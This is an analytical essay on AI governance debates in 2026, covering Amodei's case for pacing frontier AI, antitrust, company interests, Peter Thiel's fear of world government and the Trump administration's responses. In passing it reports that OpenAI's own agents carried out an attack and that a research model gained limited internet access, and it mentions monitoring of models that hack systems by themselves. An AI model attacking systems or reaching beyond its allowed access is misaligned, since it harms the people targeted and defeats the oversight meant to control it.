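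Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma (the bottom row), in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Amodei and Altman say they are in the middle row, which game theorists call an assurance game. In an assurance game, companies need only reliable information that the others have slowed down, which embedded evaluators might supply, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they will cheat unless someone punishes them. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the bank supervisors Amodei takes as his model are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

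A company can't prove that it belongs in the middle row by saying so, but it can support that claim by asking for penalties that would also apply to itself. A company that doesn't intend to cheat has little to lose from them. Anthropic has done this by proposing that the government be able to block its models. Altman proposed something similar in 2023, but his endorsement in September 2026 covered only the evaluators and the slower pace.

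The second step of the argument, that a company achieves very little by slowing down alone, depends on how long the slowdown lasts and who makes it. OpenAI and Anthropic each took steps to pause training on their own in the summer of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both companies remained at the front of the field, so they could evidently withstand a pause of days or weeks. The argument is much stronger for a pause of a year, during which several close competitors could overtake the company that paused.

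Amodei's theory of how Anthropic helps the world also counts against the second step. In what he calls the "Race to the Top," a company adopts a good practice, which attracts talented people and customers, and other companies follow. OpenAI, for example, matched the commitment on evaluators within a day. Amodei also says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. If one company's example is that powerful, it is harder to say that a unilateral promise to pause was useless. The most likely answer is that rivals copy practices that require little sacrifice, and giving a few evaluators desks and badges is a much smaller sacrifice than going a year without a new model.

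### The charge that Anthropic is racing

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the commitments it had dropped in February. Over 1,000 people signed within a week, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

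Amodei gave his side twelve days later, arguing that a careful company at the front can make the whole industry safer than it would be otherwise. He wrote that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also proposed a legal limit on how fast AI may improve itself, which would restrain Anthropic as well.

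The collective-action argument answers a charge of hypocrisy, since a company in the middle row of the table would race while also campaigning for everyone to stop. But the argument only justifies keeping up with the others, and the signers accused Anthropic of trying to be first. To defend that, Amodei also has to argue that a leader influences its rivals' safety more than a follower does. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and nobody has measured which effect is larger. His experience with recruits is some evidence that a leader has this influence, but it isn't evidence of how large the influence is.

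His promise to stop is also weaker than it sounds, because in February Anthropic withdrew a written promise of a similar kind.

Other critics think Amodei has the order of events wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard for an international deal. Development should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, while Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly. They disagree about the remedy partly because they disagree about how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in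 *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that on this point Amodei asserts, without trying to argue for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### The antitrust obstacle

If the companies agreed to slow down together, they might break American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A pact to release models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver to let rivals discuss safety. Constantin notes that the European Union could not grant such a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

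*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes another way to structure the talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. The Associated Press reported that within a week of Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the executives' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement. The suit makes Amodei's worry look less contrived, although filing a suit doesn't show that it has merit. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

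Antitrust law is an obstacle only to a private agreement among companies. A company can admit evaluators on its own, and companies that slow down because a statute requires it are not making an agreement with one another. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for doing nothing, but it is a reason to prefer legislation, which Amodei also wants.

### Interests, evidence and political money

The executives changed their positions while their companies' circumstances were changing too.

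| Change | New evidence of danger | What the company stood to gain | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman proposes licences, 2023 | Much more capable models | OpenAI was ahead, and licences burden newcomers most | Both |
| Altman rejects prior approval, 2025 | None that the danger had fallen | Speed against Chinese and American rivals | Self-interest |
| Anthropic drops its pledge, February 2026 | None that the danger had fallen | Freedom to keep up with rivals | Mostly self-interest |
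| Amodei asks for binding rules, June 2026 | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Anthropic already tests its models, so the rules would cost it less | Both |
| Altman supports a slower pace, 2026 | The attack by OpenAI's own agents | Public confidence before a planned stock offering | Both |
| Amodei asks for a slowdown, September 2026 | The same attack, and faster self-improvement | Anthropic was ahead and might stay there | Both |

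New evidence of danger explains the two changes that loosened restraints less well than it explains the others. "Mostly" is the fairer word for Anthropic's change because the company had learned since 2023 that its rivals had not made similar commitments and that governments had not required them to. That is evidence about whether the pledge would work, though it doesn't show that AI had become safer.

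In the rows marked "both", the two motives can't be told apart by timing. Critics of the September essay noticed that its position was convenient for Anthropic. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to stop open models and concentrate power with Anthropic. When the company had earlier called for the option of a pause, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) argued that Anthropic would keep bringing in billions of dollars in revenue while its competitors stood still.

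Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) supports both readings. Karpf remarked that Amodei was very concerned about AI, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf adds in a longer article that the company was boasting to investors of a potential market of $30 trillion. The offering raised about $81 billion in November, according to the Associated Press. But people who buy shares at such prices expect growth, and an executive interested only in the share price would hardly spend the preceding weeks asking governments to limit that growth, though he might if he expected the limits to hurt his rivals more.

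*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) records that the heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI also supported pacing. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay appeared. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, so self-interest predicts his answer too.

Political donations are harder to dismiss than public statements. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes most state regulation of AI, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main donors were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who gave with his wife. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. In February 2026, the month Anthropic dropped its pledge, the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

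The Brockmans' donations were personal, so they don't show what Altman wanted. But when OpenAI's president helps finance opponents of state safety laws, the company's call for a slower pace isn't enough to establish its position. Anthropic's gift is consistent with its public statements and cost it real money. The gift also supports rules that Anthropic already largely follows and some of its competitors do not, which makes the company both the Baptist and the bootlegger in the pattern Yandle described.

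## Peter Thiel and the fear of a world government

Dario Amodei has said that he would support a pause in AI development if it were global, verifiable and included China. Peter Thiel fears that kind of pause. Thiel was the first outside investor in Facebook and co-founded PayPal and Palantir, whose software governments use for surveillance. During a live interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Political Theology*, Conversations with Tyler, 2024), an audience member asked Thiel whether AI would destroy humanity. He said he was "much more worried about the humans trying to stop the AI", because a force powerful enough to stop AI would probably also be powerful enough to destroy the world.

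This is the most extreme form of what Hirschman called a jeopardy argument, in which the remedy could be as great a catastrophe as the one it prevents. Vance, whose Senate campaign Thiel financed, made a brief version of the argument when he complained about "one-world governance."

### The argument in five steps

Thiel usually presents the argument as theology. In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a 2026 essay in First Things, Thiel and Sam Wolfe call the Antichrist, a figure in Christian prophecy, "the final world tyrant". The katechon is the mysterious force that holds the Antichrist back. Thiel thinks anti-communism played this role during the Cold War.

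The argument works without either of them. Thiel gave the fullest version in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), and with his other remarks it goes like this:

1. The dangers are real. Thiel told Cowen that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously".
2. Fear of these dangers will make people accept a world government they would otherwise refuse. Thiel noticed that two novels about the Antichrist from the early 1900s never properly explain how he takes over. After 1945 the explanation is easy, because he could talk constantly about Armageddon and promise "peace and safety".
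3. That government would be tyrannical and nobody could escape it. No rival state would be left to check it, and no other country to move to. To stop people from building dangerous AI, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
4. Stopping technology is dangerous in itself. In an economy that doesn't grow, people can gain only at one another's expense, and Thiel expects their politics to become nastier and more autocratic.
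5. People should therefore worry more about a world state than about AI, especially since hardly anyone worries about it now.

The last step is weaker than it looks, because a danger doesn't become more likely when few people worry about it, although that is a good reason to study it.

Thiel was blunter in four lectures in San Francisco in 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he said the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

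### The paper Thiel is answering

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks humanity was lucky that a real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

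Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

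Bostrom sees limited promise in restricting technology or changing people's motives. That leaves preventive policing good enough to stop any individual, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. To show what such policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and alerts officers to anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output.

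Thiel told Cowen that Bostrom's remedy sounded "at least as scary as the AI". Bostrom worries about it too, writing that if a bad ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never let anyone try an alternative. He calls a surveillance system that governments build but keep in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism". He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true and whether the world should adopt these measures, but suggests starting with narrower ones, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories.

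Thiel misdescribed the paper when he said in his lectures that his three legionnaires "argue for world government to stop science". Bostrom writes that ending technological development everywhere would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is interested in policing and governance because they could make it safe for science to continue.

Other passages give Thiel better grounds for alarm. Bostrom notes that a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone in an emergency would be enough to prevent devastation. He also argues that a surveillance system may have to be in place before anyone discovers the danger it is meant to stop, since the warning could come only hours ahead. Citizens would then have to accept surveillance before anyone could show them the danger that justified it.

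### Whether fear leads to a world state

Nuclear weapons are a test of Thiel's second step. He and his interviewer at the Hoover Institution discussed *One World or None*, a 1946 American film that presented world government as the alternative to destruction. Eighty years later there is no world government, and nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom uses the same history to argue that states may fail to cooperate even when they are terrified. If he is right, fear of AI is unlikely to unite the world either.

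Cowen raised a related objection, that the world was more likely to break up into disorder than to unite. He found it hard to imagine China taking over India. Thiel replied that he would have agreed just after the attacks of September 2001, when people expected chaotic terrorism everywhere. Instead, he said, they mostly got the Patriot Act and much closer monitoring of people and money.

That is a good example of fear increasing the power of governments, but those were national governments cooperating on banking. In the 2025 lectures Thiel described "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as features of an Antichrist-like system, so he seems to count agreements between governments as at least the beginning of a world state. Counting them makes the second step more plausible, because frightened governments do sign agreements, but it weakens the third, because people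 can still vote out a government that has signed a tax treaty.

### Whether a world state would last

The economist Bryan Caplan argued that a world tyranny would be harder to end than earlier ones. In an excerpt from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (Econlib 2005), he wrote that "succession is the key to longevity". A totalitarian regime lasts if each new leader still believes in it. While free countries exist, the regime has to expose its future leaders to outside ideas or fall dangerously far behind its rivals. A world state would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant of anything better.

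Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If each leader rules for 25 years, a regime has to survive about forty successions to last a thousand years. If each succession has a 10% chance of producing a reformer who ends the regime, its chance of lasting that long is about 1.5%. If the chance of a reformer is only 1%, the regime's chance of lasting a thousand years rises to 67%.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He warned people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity that "unification itself is the greater threat". But in the same post, on Econlib (2008), he said he had never lost a night's sleep over this, and that of a long list of threats that included AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. He was therefore comparing tyranny with dangers he considered very small.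 Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more could accept his 5% and still conclude that unification is the lesser threat.

The law professor Ilya Somin makes a similar case without relying on prophecy. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by leaving. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Somin guessed that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50%", but he thought even a small chance should make people hesitate.

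### Whether controlling AI requires one

The amount of control needed depends mainly on how many people could build a dangerous system. If anyone could do it at home, as in Bostrom's story about easy nuclear bombs, only close surveillance of everyone would prevent it. If only a few states and companies could do it, they would have to cooperate, but nobody would need to watch everyone else. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, so for now frontier AI is closer to the second case.

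*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a useful test because it is one of the strictest AI proposals. The agreement, drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's bills began to apply, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 exceeded it about fourfold. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

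| | Bostrom's Panopticon | The draft agreement | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is under surveillance | Everyone, all the time | Owners of many AI chips, and thousands or tens of thousands of researchers | Nobody, but large developers must publish and report information |
| Who enforces it | Every state, perhaps under a global authority | A coalition led by the United States and China | One American state |
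| Could someone avoid it by moving? | No | Not if they want to do the forbidden research | Yes, if they stop doing business in California |

The draft agreement covers only AI and leaves other subjects to national governments, so it would not create a world state. Within AI, though, it would have some of the features Thiel fears. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, so one of the two governments in charge would be authoritarian. Other countries that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions or stronger action. A researcher who thought the ban was a mistake could not avoid it by working somewhere else.

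Some people who take the danger of AI seriously, such as Richard Ngo on LessWrong, share Thiel's worry but not his theology. One reason is that AI chips are harder to police than uranium, which advocates of control often compare them with. Uranium is mainly used for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can track it without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so an inspector may have to look at what users are doing to find out whether a chip is being used for something forbidden. Whoever controls the chips also controls something that much of the economy depends on.

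The drafters answer that inspectors mostly need to know whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. They hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually show this, but until then inspectors would need continuing physical access. The objection is therefore strong against the agreement as governments could enforce it today, but it would weaken if the devices worked.

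The drafters also warn that delay would make controls more intrusive. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as algorithms improve. If that continued, 16 chips could do after one year what takes 48 today, and after three years a single chip could do more than 16 can now. Inspectors would then have to monitor people who own one chip. Bostrom adds that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. So someone who fears the monitoring of every keystroke has a reason to support modest controls early, while there are few places to inspect.

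### Whether unregulated AI would be freer

The draft agreement's supporters admit that governments could misuse its powers, but they think "the default trajectory carries far greater authoritarianism risk". They write that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

This comparison depends on somebody learning to control a superintelligence, which the drafters think developers are not on track to do. If they are right, continued development is more likely to end in extinction, and their argument about tyranny applies only if control succeeds. That argument is more persuasive to people who think control is achievable, who may include many of Thiel's readers.

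Thiel partly accepts the concern that AI centralises power. He told Cowen that AI seemed to bring enormous returns to scale, and that a future in which only the next language model mattered would be "uncomfortably centralizing". Years earlier he had asked why, if cryptocurrency is libertarian, people can't say that AI is communist. He does not think the outcome is fixed, and wants people to push technology towards decentralisation.

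Caplan's reasoning supports the same conclusion. He wrote that the great technological danger is anything that helps a totalitarian state solve the problem of succession. A dictator might one day use AI to select and watch possible successors, or to carry on his policies after his death. AI would also make Bostrom's Panopticon practical by monitoring eight billion video feeds, which no government could hire enough people to do. A person who fears permanent tyranny therefore has reasons to restrain both AI and its regulators.

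The Catholic Herald (2026) replies on Thiel's behalf. It reads him as arguing that technological progress keeps power divided among several states, and that a world that stops inventing will drift towards a single ruler. The argument has some support in history, but it assumes that rivals can keep up. If AI speeds up its own development, the leader might pull away from everyone else, and progress would then lead to the single ruler that Thiel fears stagnation will bring.

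Thiel's fear of stagnation is a better argument against ending all research than against limiting frontier AI. The draft agreement would let people keep using existing models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Thiel asked Cowen's audience why AI should be "the only technology that matters", and said that the word "technology" once also meant new medicines, spaceships and supersonic planes. If those can still bring growth, a limit on AI need not cause stagnation. His objection is stronger if the limit lasts for decades and AI would have helped invent the medicines.

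### Comparing extinction with permanent tyranny

Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as either the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent ruin of its potential. A tyranny that never ended would meet the second condition, so Thiel's listing of a totalitarian world state alongside extinction is consistent with this definition.

Extinction is permanent, whereas a tyranny that looks permanent may collapse, as the Soviet Union did. But people would have to live under the tyranny, and some would say that centuries of misery are worse than no future at all.

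Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. If permanent tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, the treaty is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of permanent tyranny by more than 5 percentage points. Caplan's estimate of the risk of permanent tyranny from all causes over a thousand years is also 5%. If permanent tyranny is twice as bad as extinction, the treaty can add at most 2.5 points. These limits apply to the net increase, because a treaty that kept a small group from controlling a superintelligence would also prevent some tyranny. On these numbers, Thiel only has to show that the treaty would make permanent tyranny a few percentage points more likely, not that it would probably lead to tyranny.

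Thiel could also reply with a point he made to the Hoover Institution, that a world state might fail at its own task and "somehow the AI still goes mad". People would then suffer both catastrophes, and the treaty would only have delayed the one caused by AI.

### Thiel's interests

Thiel has a lot to lose from regulation. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that Thiel was an early backer of dozens of AI companies and that Palantir benefits when governments regulate surveillance technology lightly. Lichtenberg calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio". He allows that the theology may be sincere and notes that Thiel has thought about these questions for a long time.

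His more serious complaint is that the theology ends the discussion. If the people who regulate AI serve the Antichrist, nobody can ask in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. Thiel says he intends the opposite. He told the Hoover Institution that "one world or none" pushes people towards one world, whereas "Antichrist or Armageddon" makes both options sound bad and so encourages people to look for a third. But calling named people legionnaires of the Antichrist is a poor way to encourage that.

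Palantir raises the question of whether Thiel distrusts power equally when it suits him. Michaelson writes in *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist* that the American government has recently used the company's technology to identify and arrest suspected illegal immigrants. He also quotes a 2004 article in which Thiel favoured "the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services" as a path to a global American peace. Thiel's theory allows for this problem. He told Cowen that the katechon always risks becoming the Antichrist, and in his lectures he called the American empire the natural candidate for both. Someone who took that risk seriously would want strict limits on what Palantir's customers may do with its software.

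Self-interest does not fully explain Thiel's opposition to a world government, though. A government that monitored every keystroke would need a lot of surveillance software, so Palantir might profit greatly from the world state he fears.

The same argument from someone with no investments would still be a strong objection to any agreement that was worldwide, hard to leave and controlled by a few governments, and it would grow stronger as dangerous AI became cheaper to build. It would hardly apply to SB 53, or to evaluators who work inside AI companies. Whoever makes the argument should also offer an alternative, but Thiel refused in his lectures to offer a "systematic formula".

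Thiel did make one practical suggestion, which is that people who don't believe in free trade should negotiate trade treaties, because they will pay attention to the details. Governments could likewise send people who fear a world state to negotiate a treaty on AI. They might demand inspectors from more than two countries. They might also demand that several independent bodies consent before anyone sees private data, a rule Bostrom suggests for surveillance systems. The draft agreement's supporters want it to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. A sceptical negotiator might insist that governments vote every five years on whether to renew it, and might accept some risk that developers would race ahead if it lapsed.

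## The Trump administration and the AI companies' request for regulation in 2026

In September 2026, Vice President JD Vance brought Thiel's fear of a world state into an ordinary policy dispute when he accused AI developers of wanting "one-world governance". President Trump opposed the companies' request for regulation on the grounds that the danger was a hoax. David Sacks, an investor and the president's former chief adviser on AI, opposed it because he thought a regulator would help one company dominate the industry. Yet in June the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

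### Vance's statements on AI

In February 2025, a few weeks after taking office, Vance told an international summit in Paris that AI was as important as the steam engine and promised to cut red tape (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. As a senator in July 2024, he had already warned that rules written under pressure from the leading companies would benefit them.

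Three months after Paris, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He accepted the premise for the sake of argument and replied that a rival would not comply. He worried about Chinese domination rather than a Chinese accident, so even this answer was more about national power than safety.

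On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them". Prokerala's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that this seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not name the companies or explain what they hoped to gain. But he also said that the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly", and that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any rules "so that we actually are able to make it stick".

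In his *All-In* interview that week, Vance withdrew part of the accusation, saying of Amodei's campaign, "It's not about regulatory capture", according to Times of Oman. The two remarks are consistent if Vance thinks Amodei sincerely believes in regulation, like Yandle's Baptists, while some of the other executives want it for profit, like the bootleggers. But if Amodei is sincere, Vance needs a reason to think the proposal itself is bad, and the only one he gave was that it would create a world government.

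Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) reports that around 1 October Vance compared the furore over AI, and the attempts to regulate it, with the authorities' response to COVID-19. The comparison could mean that people are exaggerating the danger. It could also be a jeopardy argument, that governments will use a real danger to take powers they don't need. A person can believe both that COVID-19, which killed over a million Americans, was terrible and that some of the restrictions were a mistake.

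Other writers have argued the analogy in more detail and reached opposite conclusions. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* warns that governments rarely give up extraordinary powers claimed for the sake of safety, and finds the same dynamics in discussions of AI oversight. Borelli, in *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, draws his lesson from risky virus research instead, and wants "speed limits" and brakes for AI, along with a deal in which China also paces its progress. The better lesson depends on whether AI now more closely resembles the virus research or the lockdowns. Nobody can impose a lockdown on an AI system that has already spread across the internet, so Borelli's comparison is closer to the catastrophe Amodei describes.

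### The dangers Vance accepts

Vance has expressed several fears about AI, but few are about catastrophe. In February 2026 he was worried about companies quietly using AI to monitor Americans (Market Realist, *JD Vance is worried about companies quietly using AI to monitor Americans*, 2026). He told graduates of the Air Force Academy that humans must make life-and-death decisions. On a Christian podcast he described "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies and called the use of AI for marital advice "kind of satanic" (Axios, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). He has, however, doubted predictions of mass unemployment (NTD, *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone's Job*, 2025).

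In the *All-In* interview, Vance treated one catastrophic risk as real. He spoke of a "cyber hacking tool" that had come out of Anthropic's newest models and of companies "desperate" for defences against it. He therefore accepts at least part of the case about misuse. He has not said publicly that he expects AI to escape human control or kill a large number of people. His remarks about Frankenstein don't establish that he does, because he told people who believed they were building a monster what they should do about it, without saying whether he believed it himself.

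### "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

Vance advised any AI company that was building Frankenstein to stop. If it was too late for that, he said, the company should build "the defensive mechanism" and give it to the businesses that were asking for it.

The first part goes further than Amodei did, since he asked companies to slow down and rejected a stop. It also conflicts with what Vance told Douthat. If an American pause is useless because China would carry on, then a pause by Anthropic is useless because OpenAI, Google and China would all carry on. It is a respectable moral view that anyone who thinks they are building a monster has a duty to stop, whatever others do, but that duty would apply to a country as much as to a company. Amodei asked for government action because he wanted his competitors to slow down too, and Vance's answer offers no way to achieve that.

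The second part is a real alternative, at least for hacking. A model that can find flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems before a criminal with a similar model attacks them. This works because the hospital can fix software quickly, whereas a vaccine against an engineered virus would take months to make and distribute. Defensive tools help even less against an AI system that its own developer can't control.

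Vance blamed the companies for withholding these tools, but his own administration had helped to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given access only to a limited group of companies, so that they could secure their software. When it planned to expand the group from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected for security reasons, according to Platformer. Officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the larger group and the government, which the company denied. The security concern was reasonable, because each additional user creates another opportunity for someone to steal or misuse the model. The administration's policy may also have changed by September.

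### What Amodei had asked for

Amodei's September essay proposed no body with authority over states. Even if China refused to take part, Congress could adopt the parts of his plan that concern American companies.

Vance might have had an earlier proposal in mind. In June Anthropic had called for the option of a pause, which Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes as a mechanism that could enforce and monitor an optional slowdown. Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, from July, may also want strong international institutions. An international inspection system could grow into something more powerful, as Thiel fears. Vance could reasonably have argued that Amodei's plan might lead there, but he instead described that outcome as if Amodei had proposed it.

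### Trump's denial and Sacks's fear of centralisation

On the day of Vance's "Trojan horse" remark, Trump denied the danger, writing that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". *Vice President JD Vance Comments on AI Frontier Companies Requesting Govt Regulation* (sundance, 2026) reproduces the post. Trump also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (Global News, 2026). He added that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI.

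Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant the question to raise suspicion, but it contradicts the usual suspicion that Anthropic expects to profit from the rules. If strong regulation would bankrupt the leading AI companies, their request for it is evidence that they mean what they say.

In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", made the usual accusation of "regulatory capture" against Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei responded by stressing how much he agreed with Vance. By May 2026 Sacks had left that job for a place on the president's council of science and technology advisers, and he attacked the "DMV for AI" in August. In September, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating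 ambition*, still called him a Trump AI adviser.

Sacks argued that AI models would wait in long queues for approval while China imposed no such constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He also wrote that Amodei considers the most advanced AI too dangerous to share widely, whereas Sacks's side considers it "too powerful to centralize". He therefore accepts that AI poses a danger by concentrating power. In 2025 he said that he worried less about *The Terminator* than about George Orwell's *1984*, in which a state controls what people know. He has been much more dismissive of other risks, and blamed a "doomer industrial complex" for spreading fear.

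His worry about centralisation is a sound reason to examine who could afford a licence. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Such an exemption would deal with much of the capture problem, but not the queues. Kahn adds that China already has some AI laws stricter than America's, for example on labelling AI-generated content. But those laws are much less of a burden than pre-release testing for catastrophic risks, so they only partly answer Sacks's point about competition.

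Sacks also had a financial interest in the outcome. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. He disputed the article, and the White House had granted him ethics waivers. Like Andreessen's investments, his give him a reason to oppose costly licensing, but his argument about queues could still be right.

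### How the administration used its own powers

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order that companies share safety test results with the government before releasing new models. The Commerce Department later renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

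Mythos Preview changed this policy. Platformer reports that by early May 2026 the White House was considering a formal review of new models, and that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to give the renamed center early access to their models. In June Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework", under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rejected any licensing requirement.

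On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules that restrict which foreigners may receive sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, which it had launched three days earlier. The department let both return on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in *Lawfare*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework.

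The controls lasted 19 days but had effects abroad. Kahn cites a *Financial Times* report that the June restrictions were part of the reason the British government began to assess how losing access to American models would affect its economy and security.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, was much gentler. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the companies committed themselves to:

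1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, including any risk that it helps with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, or hacks into systems by itself.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that hears from all of them.

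The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord has no penalties and creates no legal requirements, although it allows for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu.

The administration then set deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for the controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before it is settled what the auditors must check. The one-month gap does little harm, since an audit takes longer than that to prepare. Late standards, or weak ones written by the companies, would do much more harm.

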